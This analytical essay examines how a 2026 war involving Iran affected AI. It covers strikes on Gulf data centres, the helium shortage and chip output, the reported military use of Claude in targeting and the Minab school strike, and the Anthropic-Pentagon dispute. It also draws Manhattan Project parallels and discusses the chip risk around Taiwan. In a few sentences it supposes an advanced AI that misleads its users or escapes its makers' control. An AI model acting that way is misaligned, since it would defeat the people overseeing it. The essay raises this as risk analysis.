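| Weapon | Launched | Hit | Did not hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 93% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 95% |
| Total | 7,409 | 403 | 95% |

These rates are impressive but less reassuring for the owner of a particular building, because more than 400 weapons still hit something in less than ten weeks. A data centre full of AI chips also costs far more than most of what surrounds it. The figures predate the July strikes on Bahrain and Amazon's September decision to give up on the lost data.

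Other analysts expect at least some capacity to move. Investors told Semafor that Europe stood to gain, and one private equity manager was seeing more interest in European data centres than expected. Winston Ma, an AI investor and a professor at New York University, predicted that the large cloud companies would spread their risk across more regions. He said Gulf funds could pay for the buildings and power, but without long-term commitments from Western companies they might end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

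*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the early September news report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in which Ma's comments appear, has the most useful evidence of what companies were doing. Work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued, and its developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. Amazon agreed to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open its Saudi data centres to customers in November. These commitments are small beside the gigawatts that Gulf governments have announced. An adviser to data-centre operators said that local investors were undeterred, while foreign ones were divided between carrying on and waiting.

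The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. This is weak evidence of a retreat caused by the war, because OpenAI had also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects. The company said it was still making good progress in the UAE. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) offers better evidence of delay. It reports that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, held up deliveries of hardware.

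Soliman seems right that the Gulf governments will keep building, and the sceptics seem right that foreign companies will be slower to commit. Neither outcome would change the pace of AI much. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion. At that price, Amazon's infrastructure budget for a single year could pay for four to seven gigawatts, so the industry could make up for a delay to Stargate UAE's one gigawatt by building elsewhere. G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the campus, already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home. Being close to users in Mumbai also matters much less for training a model than for answering questions with it.

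A long war could affect AI more by reducing the Gulf's ability to invest abroad. State-backed funds in the region are important investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Soliman accepts that the war has strained Gulf governments' budgets. But Gulf funding for AI has continued so far. In July, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever.

In 2026 the US government also made it easier for the UAE to get advanced AI chips by allowing certain companies, including G42, to buy them without asking for permission each time. This may have more influence on who controls advanced AI than the damage to Amazon's buildings. But the UAE had been seeking such access for years, and it is unclear whether the war affected the decision.

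### Why chip factories need helium

Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium before the war. Helium is mainly a by-product of natural gas processing, and Qatar normally ships its helium through the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Iran's closure of the strait severely reduced Qatar's exports and that Iranian strikes on Qatari infrastructure reduced supply further. In November, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (Marketplace, 2026) still described about 30% of world supply as cut off.

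Chipmakers build chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, which heat up during many of the steps. Helium carries the heat away better than other gases, and it does not harm the wafer because it does not react with anything. Neon does not react either, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. The practical choice is to use less helium or to capture and reuse it. MRI scanners can recycle their helium with some redesign, and chip factories can recover some of theirs, but installing the equipment takes time.

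The shortage caused a scramble for supplies:

- Russia restricted its helium exports in April to protect its own users.
- Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced in June that it would raise helium prices by more than 30% on average, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).
- China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the trouble in the Middle East to end quickly.
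- The United States added helium to its list of critical materials in October, which makes more government finance available to producers. It had finished selling its own national helium system only two years earlier.

Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, looked especially exposed. In 2025 it got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). At the end of July, Yu (2026) still warned of a threat to the most advanced factories in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*.

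Chipmakers sounded less worried. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said early in the war that it had several suppliers and enough stock, and that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it, though it had an incentive to reassure its customers. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, said that one of its three suppliers had limited deliveries.

### What happened to chip production

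The most confident prediction came from Hutcheson (2026) of the research firm TechInsights, who argued on 31 March in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* that the helium shortage would probably have almost no effect on chip sales. He looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, including one that destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after each disaster, sales were on average slightly above their five-year moving average. Hutcheson credited the industry's supply managers, whom he considers the best in the world.

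The method has some weaknesses. Hutcheson's moving average is centred, so it covers time after each disaster as well as before, and a lasting drop in sales would have lowered the baseline too. He also had only nine cases, which may not resemble the loss of a gas that has no good substitute. He acknowledged that the small differences might be noise, but argued that even this would mean there had been no real shortage.

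His prediction has held up well so far. The trade association SEMI (2026) reported that silicon wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter of the war, were 7.4% higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter they were 13.4% higher, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Manufacturers would be unlikely to buy more and more of this raw material for six months if they could not use it, though a factory could in theory store blank wafers while it waited for helium.

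Chip sales grew even faster, reaching $517.7 billion in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). That was 24.1% more than in the previous quarter, while wafer shipments rose by only 5.1%. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive chips probably explain much of the difference, so wafer shipments are a better guide to factory output.

Production might have grown faster with plenty of helium, and these totals would not show whether a few small factories had to cut back. But a chemist who spoke to Marketplace in November had not heard of any company closing a plant. There is no sign that the shortage reduced the supply of AI chips.

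Chipmakers probably coped partly by outbidding other helium users, since a factory that makes very valuable chips can pay much more for helium than a shop that sells balloons. This works only up to a point. If chip factories used a quarter of the world's helium, for example, and supply fell by 30%, other users would have to cut their consumption by 40% for the factories to keep using the same amount. Stocks and extra production elsewhere would reduce that figure.

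New trade routes helped too. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). This trade may outlast the shortage, and it gives the United States more influence over three countries that are essential to AI hardware. Like the pandemic, the war seems to have had more effect on governments' chip policies than on the number of chips.

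### Maven, Claude and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images with other intelligence to help US officers find targets and plan attacks. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Kahn writes that several news organisations reported that the military had used Claude in the war to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. These descriptions are so broad that helping to identify targets could mean either summarising a thousand intelligence reports or recommending that a particular building be destroyed, which would give the model very different amounts of influence.

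One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

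Nobody outside the investigation can say whether Maven suggested the school as a target or only displayed a target that analysts had chosen earlier. It is also not publicly known whether Claude processed any of the relevant intelligence, or what the officer who approved the strike saw beforehand.

Outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government blamed old maps and databases that showed the embassy in the wrong place. If the records on Minab were wrong, a slower system using them might have made the same mistake.

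AI could still have contributed by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had checked them around the clock, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. Military planners prepare many targets long before a war, so these figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the school. But human approval of every strike is less valuable when a system produces targets faster than people can examine them.

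This resembles the hasty wartime deployment that Kempkey and colleagues warn about, but they were concerned with people losing control of an AI system, and there is no suggestion that Claude or Maven pursued goals of its own. The worry about Minab is that people may have trusted a system too much. Such trust would be much more dangerous with a more capable AI that was trying to mislead its users.

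### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was using Anthropic's Claude in the war on Iran while military leaders were trying to get rid of it. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to supply the Pentagon, but its terms did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

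On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop the two restrictions. He gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work, and the US government normally reserves it for companies through which a foreign enemy might interfere with American systems.

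OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. It said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although they relied more on existing law. Critics said the wording on surveillance was too weak, and OpenAI had it changed within days.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

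The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Armed forces also need to know that their equipment will work during a war. Amodei replied that current AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Officials can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Much the same fear led Congress to stop Total Information Awareness in 2003.

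The government could have chosen another supplier. It went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with other customers, which gave every AI company a reason to avoid setting limits that officials might dislike. That could matter a great deal if a company one day needs to refuse a government request that would make an advanced system less safe.

The restrictions themselves had little bearing on the war. Neither prevented Claude from helping people choose targets, so even if Anthropic had won the argument completely, Claude might still have had a part in the strike on Minab. A company that wanted to prevent that would need rules on how much time and information people must have before they approve an attack. It would also need a way to check that people followed those rules, which is hard on classified networks.

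The war probably did not cause the government's demands either. Hegseth had already told officials in January to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Companies had also been relaxing their rules for years. In early 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, and in early 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. No leading company appears to have changed a rule because of the war. During the war, the Pentagon kept using Claude after the president had told agencies to stop, which showed how much it depended on commercial AI.

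### Data centres as military assets

The damage to Amazon's data centres and the loss of helium had no visible effect on the pace of frontier AI, and there is no evidence that either changed how carefully companies develop it. The more plausible risk comes from the military using the same models and data centres as everyone else.

RUSI explains that the laws of war protect a data centre serving only civilians, but one that also does military work can be a lawful target if the military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker usually cannot tell which kind it is, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers and can move work from one building to another. As armed forces use more commercial AI, their enemies will have more reason to treat every large data centre as a military one. Zachary Kallenborn, co-author of *Existential Terrorism*, told Kahn that data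 centres would become more frequent targets if they became important for military information.

Governments would then have good reason to protect data centres. Soliman suggests that the largest clusters may need their own air defences, and that Gulf states and the United States should give computing infrastructure the same priority as energy facilities. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A government that defends a data centre with missiles will probably want some control over what happens inside it, so protecting data centres could lead to securitisation even if no official sets out to take over the industry.

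Military protection of data centres could make AI safer in one respect, because models are harder to steal from better-guarded sites. But it would also make the sites harder for outsiders to inspect. An international agreement to limit advanced AI would require governments to let outside inspectors into their largest data centres. Governments would be much less willing to do this if their militaries also used those data centres to choose targets, or if they feared that an enemy could use an inspector's report to decide what to attack.

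None of this has happened yet on a scale that would affect the leading AI developers, whose largest data centres are mostly in the United States. The war may have made such an agreement a little harder to reach, but it is too early to say by how much. The effect would probably be much greater in a war between countries that were both building advanced AI, since each would see the other's data centres as a threat in themselves.

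## The Second World War and the atomic bomb as a model for wartime AI

No two countries have fought a major war while both were trying to build advanced AI. The nearest precedent is the Second World War, when the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on an atomic bomb. Only the United States finished one before the war ended, after a hurried and secret programme. A war between countries developing AI might lead to similarly hurried and secret programmes.

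### From disaster to war to careless AI

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, argued that disasters could make AI more dangerous by causing wars. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he considered pandemics, financial collapse, nuclear war and other events that would probably leave many people alive. His argument runs as follows:

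1. Disasters disrupt societies, which makes war more likely.
2. War speeds up technology, because governments spend heavily on it. It also makes them more willing to take risks to be first, and less able to cooperate with their rivals.
3. Governments will probably either build AGI or control whoever builds it, so hostility between them will affect how it turns out.
4. Countries at war or close to it will therefore build whatever AGI they can get to work, with less care and less compromise.

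Tomasik uses "compromise" to mean an outcome in which people with different values each get part of what they want. He guessed that a race could make the future from 10% to 1,000% worse than careful development would, a range so wide that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

His main evidence is that nuclear weapons programmes have always followed international conflict. The United States and Germany ran theirs during the Second World War, and the Cold War drove those of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India built its bomb after a conflict with China, Pakistan began its programme after losing a war with India in 1971, and Israel responded to conflict with its neighbours.

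The pattern is real but unsurprising, because a nuclear weapon is only useful to a country with enemies. AI is also useful to hospitals, banks and anyone who writes software. Many countries have fought wars without seeking a bomb, and Sweden seriously considered building one in the 1950s although it had not fought a war since 1814. Sweden feared the Soviet Union, which suggests that expecting a war can be enough to make a country consider a bomb.

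The claim that disasters lead to war has less support. COVID-19 worsened relations between the United States and China but did not lead to war between them. Tomasik is more convincing when he says that wars tend to cause further wars, as the First World War did. The other steps in his argument do not depend on disasters causing war, since a war that began for any reason could have the same effect on AI.

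In 2015, Tomasik added a note that he no longer supported work to prevent existential risks other than AGI. His main reason was that some disasters, such as engineered diseases, seemed to have a real chance of killing everyone instead of only causing chaos and conflict. He was writing for people who care only about reducing suffering, and extinction would also prevent future suffering. Somebody who thinks human extinction would be terrible can reject his conclusion about preventing these risks and still accept his argument about war and AI.

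Other researchers have linked war to dangerous technology without relying on Tomasik's moral views. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) argues that war between great powers makes the development of unsafe technology more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* suggests that preventing such wars would reduce competitive pressure, and perhaps other risks as a result. Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, has said that this pressure makes military planners feel they have to develop a technology if a rival might be developing it, even if they know little about what the rival is doing.

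### What the war paid for

Scientists knew by early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the US government did little about it for more than three years. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the government spent about $15 million on the bomb between October 1939 and late 1942, and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years, the period usually called the Manhattan Project.

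The whole programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. At its peak in 1944, it used about 0.4% of US GDP and employed some 125,000 people. Because time was scarcer than money, the managers pursued several ways of making a bomb at once instead of choosing the most promising. The programme's cost equalled only nine days of American war spending, so it was much easier to justify than it would have been in peacetime.

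The war slowed some other nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but gave it much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. When the work picked up again in 1943, it involved about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Britain was ahead in theoretical work but had no industry to spare, so it sent scientists to help the Americans. War seems to have sped up work on the bomb only in a rich country whose factories were out of the enemy's reach. The United States might not have that advantage in a war with China.

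### The race against Germany

Many of the scientists in the American and British programmes joined because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have any. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, explains that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped Compton argue for faster work on his own project.

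At about the same time, Germany decided not to prioritize the bomb, because officials thought it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Historians still disagree about how close Germany could have come. Ord considers the threat serious even in hindsight, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic means. Even if they are right, the Allies could not have known this in 1942, so racing was reasonable.

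The race became a less reasonable justification once the evidence had changed. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this while any real doubt remained. In November 1944, the scientific leader of a mission that followed Allied troops into captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

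The Americans then sped up their work on the bomb. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, traces this to a decision made in December 1944 to have the bomb ready for use before the war ended. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and they dropped two on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, once it was clear there was no German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had accused him of spying, and even after he showed that their evidence was false, they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going.

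Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this account some 40 years later and was also explaining his own choice, but the motives he describes are common enough that AI researchers would probably have them too.

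The money already spent may also have mattered. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan knew the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. According to Ord, Byrnes opposed the petition, it never reached Truman, and Groves fired many of the signers.

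The United States still had a military reason to continue because it was fighting Japan, so the case does not prove that crash programmes can never be stopped. But it suggests that a race may continue after one side learns that its rival has dropped out, because officials may not believe the evidence, or may have found other uses for the technology by the time they do. A government that began a secret AI project out of fear of China might carry on for similar reasons even if it learned that China was far behind.

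### The fear of setting fire to the air

In 1942, physicists on the project considered whether a nuclear explosion could destroy the world by accident. Edward Teller had noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if it became hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. That energy could heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

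A bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion in the hot air produced energy faster than the air lost it. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that such a runaway reaction was very unlikely. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Arthur Compton later recalled that he and Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, had agreed in 1942 that they needed more experiments. The Americans tested the bomb in July 1945 without those measurements.

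Teller and two colleagues did not write a formal report until 1946. They found that the air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, unless somebody built far larger bombs. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen fuses and found that it does so even less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the results were wanted.

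The 1946 report compared energy gains with losses and did not calculate the odds of disaster, though in a popular version of the story the decision rested on known odds. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large. Neither figure is very reliable. Nautilus describes the reality as "more mundane", with Oppenheimer losing his fear of an accidental reaction fairly quickly.

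This episode only partially supports the idea that war makes people reckless. The physicists took the danger seriously and assigned some of their best people to study it. Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. But wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work, and the physicists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. Ord suggests the project could have asked a second team to study the question independently, or told a group to make the best possible case against going ahead.

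Ord also doubts that the calculation was as safe as it looked, because American bomb designers made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 5 megatons, but it was about three times as powerful because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. The comparison may be a little harsh, since the 1954 designers needed an accurate prediction, while the earlier group only needed to show that energy losses would exceed gains under pessimistic assumptions.

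AI developers have no similar calculation for alignment. They have to judge from tests and other indirect evidence whether a system will behave safely, and experts can disagree about what the evidence means. Outside review would therefore be more valuable for AI than it was for the bomb, and a secret wartime project would make such review harder to get.

### A bomb built in peacetime

Without the war, the first atomic bomb would probably have come later. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), Wellerstein explains that by early 1941 the American committee in charge thought a bomb was possible but unlikely to be ready soon. British scientists had concluded that it would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and one of them flew to the United States to make sure the Americans understood. Wellerstein thinks that without this push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb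 by the summer of 1945.

Governments would have had much less reason to pursue the atomic bomb in peacetime. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American leaders would have rejected any very expensive project that seemed useless against Germany. Many of the people who made the project succeed were also in Britain or the United States because of Hitler. Ord reports that 14 past or future Nobel laureates left Germany shortly after Hitler came to power.

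Nobody can say how long the delay would have been. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and both had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. A delay of 5 to 15 years therefore seems plausible. Physicists would still have understood the basic idea, since several worked out within weeks of hearing about fission that it might cause a chain reaction.

It is less clear that a slower programme would have been safer. Scientists could have published more and checked each other's work, and the first country to finish might not have been at war. But more countries might have finished at about the same time. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to process uranium that was about 50 times as efficient as wartime methods. If a bomb had been that much cheaper from the start, more governments could have afforded one.

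### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Manhattan Project depended on wartime funding, whereas AI already attracts enough investment without a war. Amazon's infrastructure budget for 2026 is about five times the cost of the whole atomic bomb programme in today's money. Businesses and consumers pay for AI because they find it useful, whereas only governments wanted atomic bombs. War could still shift AI spending towards military uses, but it probably could not produce anything like the hundredfold increase of the 1940s.

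AI developers are also racing already. Ord hoped that new technologies would avoid an arms race like the one for the bomb, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the technologies were not weapons. Since then, companies have raced for customers and investment, and the American and Chinese governments have come to see AI as a contest between them. Some of the harm that Tomasik expected from war would therefore occur even without one, so a war can be blamed only for the additional racing it causes.

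That additional racing could still be serious. Competing companies are subject to the same laws, and their staff can change jobs or talk to the press. Countries at war can't sign contracts with each other or sue, and they treat people who share information as traitors. A government may also fear that delaying a weapon will lose it the war, which is worse than the money a company may lose by delaying a product.

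An atomic bomb had no goals of its own, so the country that built one first could expect to control it. But a country that rushes to develop advanced AI may build a misaligned system, lose control of it and gain nothing from being first. Leaders who understood this risk would have less reason to race than the Allies had, but wartime leaders might not believe the warnings, or might think defeat would be just as bad.

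The leading country also could not count on a long lead. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of American and British research. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would reach rivals within about two months to two years. He concludes that developers should not build a powerful system first and leave safety until the end, because they may have almost no time left for it. A war would probably bring tighter security, but would also give enemy spies a stronger reason to steal research.

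### Stephen Clare's estimate

The Manhattan Project is an example of how war could affect AI, but it doesn't show how likely such a war is. In 2022, Stephen Clare estimated a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, counting the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers. He put the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and the chance of an existential disaster caused by great-power war at 1% to 2%.

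According to the reply *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he later raised the first estimate to about 45%. The reply disputes another of his estimates, a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone.

If advanced AI arrives soon, most of this risk would come too late to affect it. Spreading the 35% evenly over the years to 2100 gives a chance of about 2% in any four years and about 7% in any fourteen. The true risk is unlikely to be constant from year to year, and rapid progress in AI might make war more likely by frightening whichever country was falling behind.

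Clare describes three kinds of pathway from great-power rivalry to existential catastrophe:

- **Tension without war.** Rival governments cooperate less on other dangers and hurry to develop risky technologies.
- **War that causes a catastrophe directly.** This could happen through nuclear weapons or through more destructive weapons that do not exist yet.
- **War that leaves the world vulnerable.** A second disaster might strike before civilisation recovers, or the winner might impose its values permanently. Clare put each of these at about one in 10,000 even if a war happened.

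More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons. He thought there was a better than even chance that somebody would develop them this century, and a 30% to 70% chance that a country would use them in a great-power war. If they were used, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at between 0.5% and 25%. With a 50% chance that the weapons exist, the lowest figures give a risk of less than 0.1% if there is a great-power war, and the highest give almost 9%. Clare said that some of his probabilities might change tenfold with more research.

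He also estimated the risk from the same weapons without a war, which is needed to work out how much difference war makes. Suppose the weapons have a 60% chance of existing. In a war, they might have a 50% chance of being used and, if used, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 3%. Without a war, the chance of use might be 15% and the chance of catastrophe if used 5%, for a total of 0.45%. These numbers fit Clare's ranges, and on these assumptions war would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk.

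Clare left tension out of the model because he was too unsure of its effects. It might block a treaty or speed up a dangerous technology, but it might also encourage governments to develop better defences, and a divided world might be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. However, leaving tension out has the same effect on the total as assuming that it does no harm. The model also misses much of what matters most for AI, since governments can race and refuse to cooperate without going to war. The 1% to 2% is therefore not an estimate of how much great-power rivalry adds to AI risk.

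Clare reports that several academics who saw the model "kind of hated it". They complained that it ignored feedback, such as new weapons making countries more afraid of each other, and that it left out smaller states, whose disputes can draw in the great powers. Clare still found it useful for comparing pathways. That seems fair, because his pathways differ so much that even big errors might not change their ranking.

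### How a war could make AI safer

War could reduce the danger from AI by destroying the means to build it, much as the German invasion set back the Soviet bomb. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips, and a large nuclear war could end AI development for generations. Governments might also divert researchers and electricity to more urgent work. Germany made a similar choice in 1942, when it judged that it could not spare the resources for a bomb that might not be ready in time.

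Some wartime technology could help too. Clare points out that defences built against deliberate attacks may also protect people from accidents. For AI, these might include stronger security around model weights and better ways to detect and shut down a system that behaves dangerously. Armed forces would have reasons to pay for these defences, though they would probably spend more on making their own AI powerful.

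A terrible war might also persuade governments to cooperate afterwards, as when they founded the United Nations after the Second World War. Tomasik compares this to inoculation, in which a smaller harm protects against a larger one, but he thinks wars more often lead to further wars.

The history of the bomb mostly supports his doubts. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused to make concessions to the Soviets. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets, although he is not sure it would have prevented the Cold War.

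The United States made a more formal attempt in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), find that such radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

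The timing made agreement harder. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, about three weeks before the first atomic test, and most of them did not know about the bomb. By the time governments discussed controlling it, one already had it and another was working hard to catch up. If a war led to advanced AI before peace was made, negotiators would face the same problem, and they might also have to deal with an AI that its own makers could not control.

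## A war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China regards as its own territory and has never ruled out taking by force. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and might fight to defend it. Taiwan also makes most of the chips that train and run advanced AI. A war there could therefore cut off the AI industry's most important input and set the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, against each other.

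### How AI depends on Taiwan

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay other companies, usually TSMC, to make them. AI needs the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and about 90% of these come from factories in Taiwan, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives, but most designers have stayed with TSMC because getting a chip working on another company's process takes years, according to Stratechery's essay *TSMC Risk* (early 2026).

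The industry also has no spare capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026 that cloud companies had told him that they had arranged their electricity years before and that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck. A war over Taiwan would affect the newest chips most. The 2021 shortage mostly affected older chips, which is partly why AI development came through it so well.

Packaging is a separate bottleneck. An AI processor contains several pieces of silicon, which one factory makes and another joins to each other and to fast memory. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too. Stratechery notes that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so American production still depended on Taiwan. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. It also signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to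 expand capacity in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

In December 2026, only one of TSMC's Arizona factories is making chips in volume. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

- The first factory has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. AI companies have to share it with other customers, including Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it this year.
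- The second should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027.
- The third should produce still more advanced chips by the end of the decade.
- TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December and has announced no production date.

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, including $100 billion added in July (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The US government wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029, a goal that Taiwan has called "impossible". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. TSMC has since enlarged its plans, but its schedule still suggests a date of around 2030.

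### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could put pressure on Taiwan in several ways, and they would have very different effects on AI.

| Action | What China would do | What would stop | How soon chip supply could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Its coastguard inspects or turns back ships and calls this law enforcement | Some sea cargo, but perhaps not chips, which mostly leave by air | Days or weeks |
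| Blockade | Its armed forces close sea and air routes | Chip exports, and eventually production, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel | Months, if the factories are undamaged |
| Invasion | Its troops try to take the island | Production and exports, perhaps permanently | Years |

The recovery times are rough guesses. Any of these actions could lead to the next. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, an analysis for investors, suggests that a full quarantine would provoke a diplomatic backlash but might not lead to sanctions on China or a large movement of American forces. That makes it a less risky option for China, and it would probably have little effect on AI unless it grew into a blockade.

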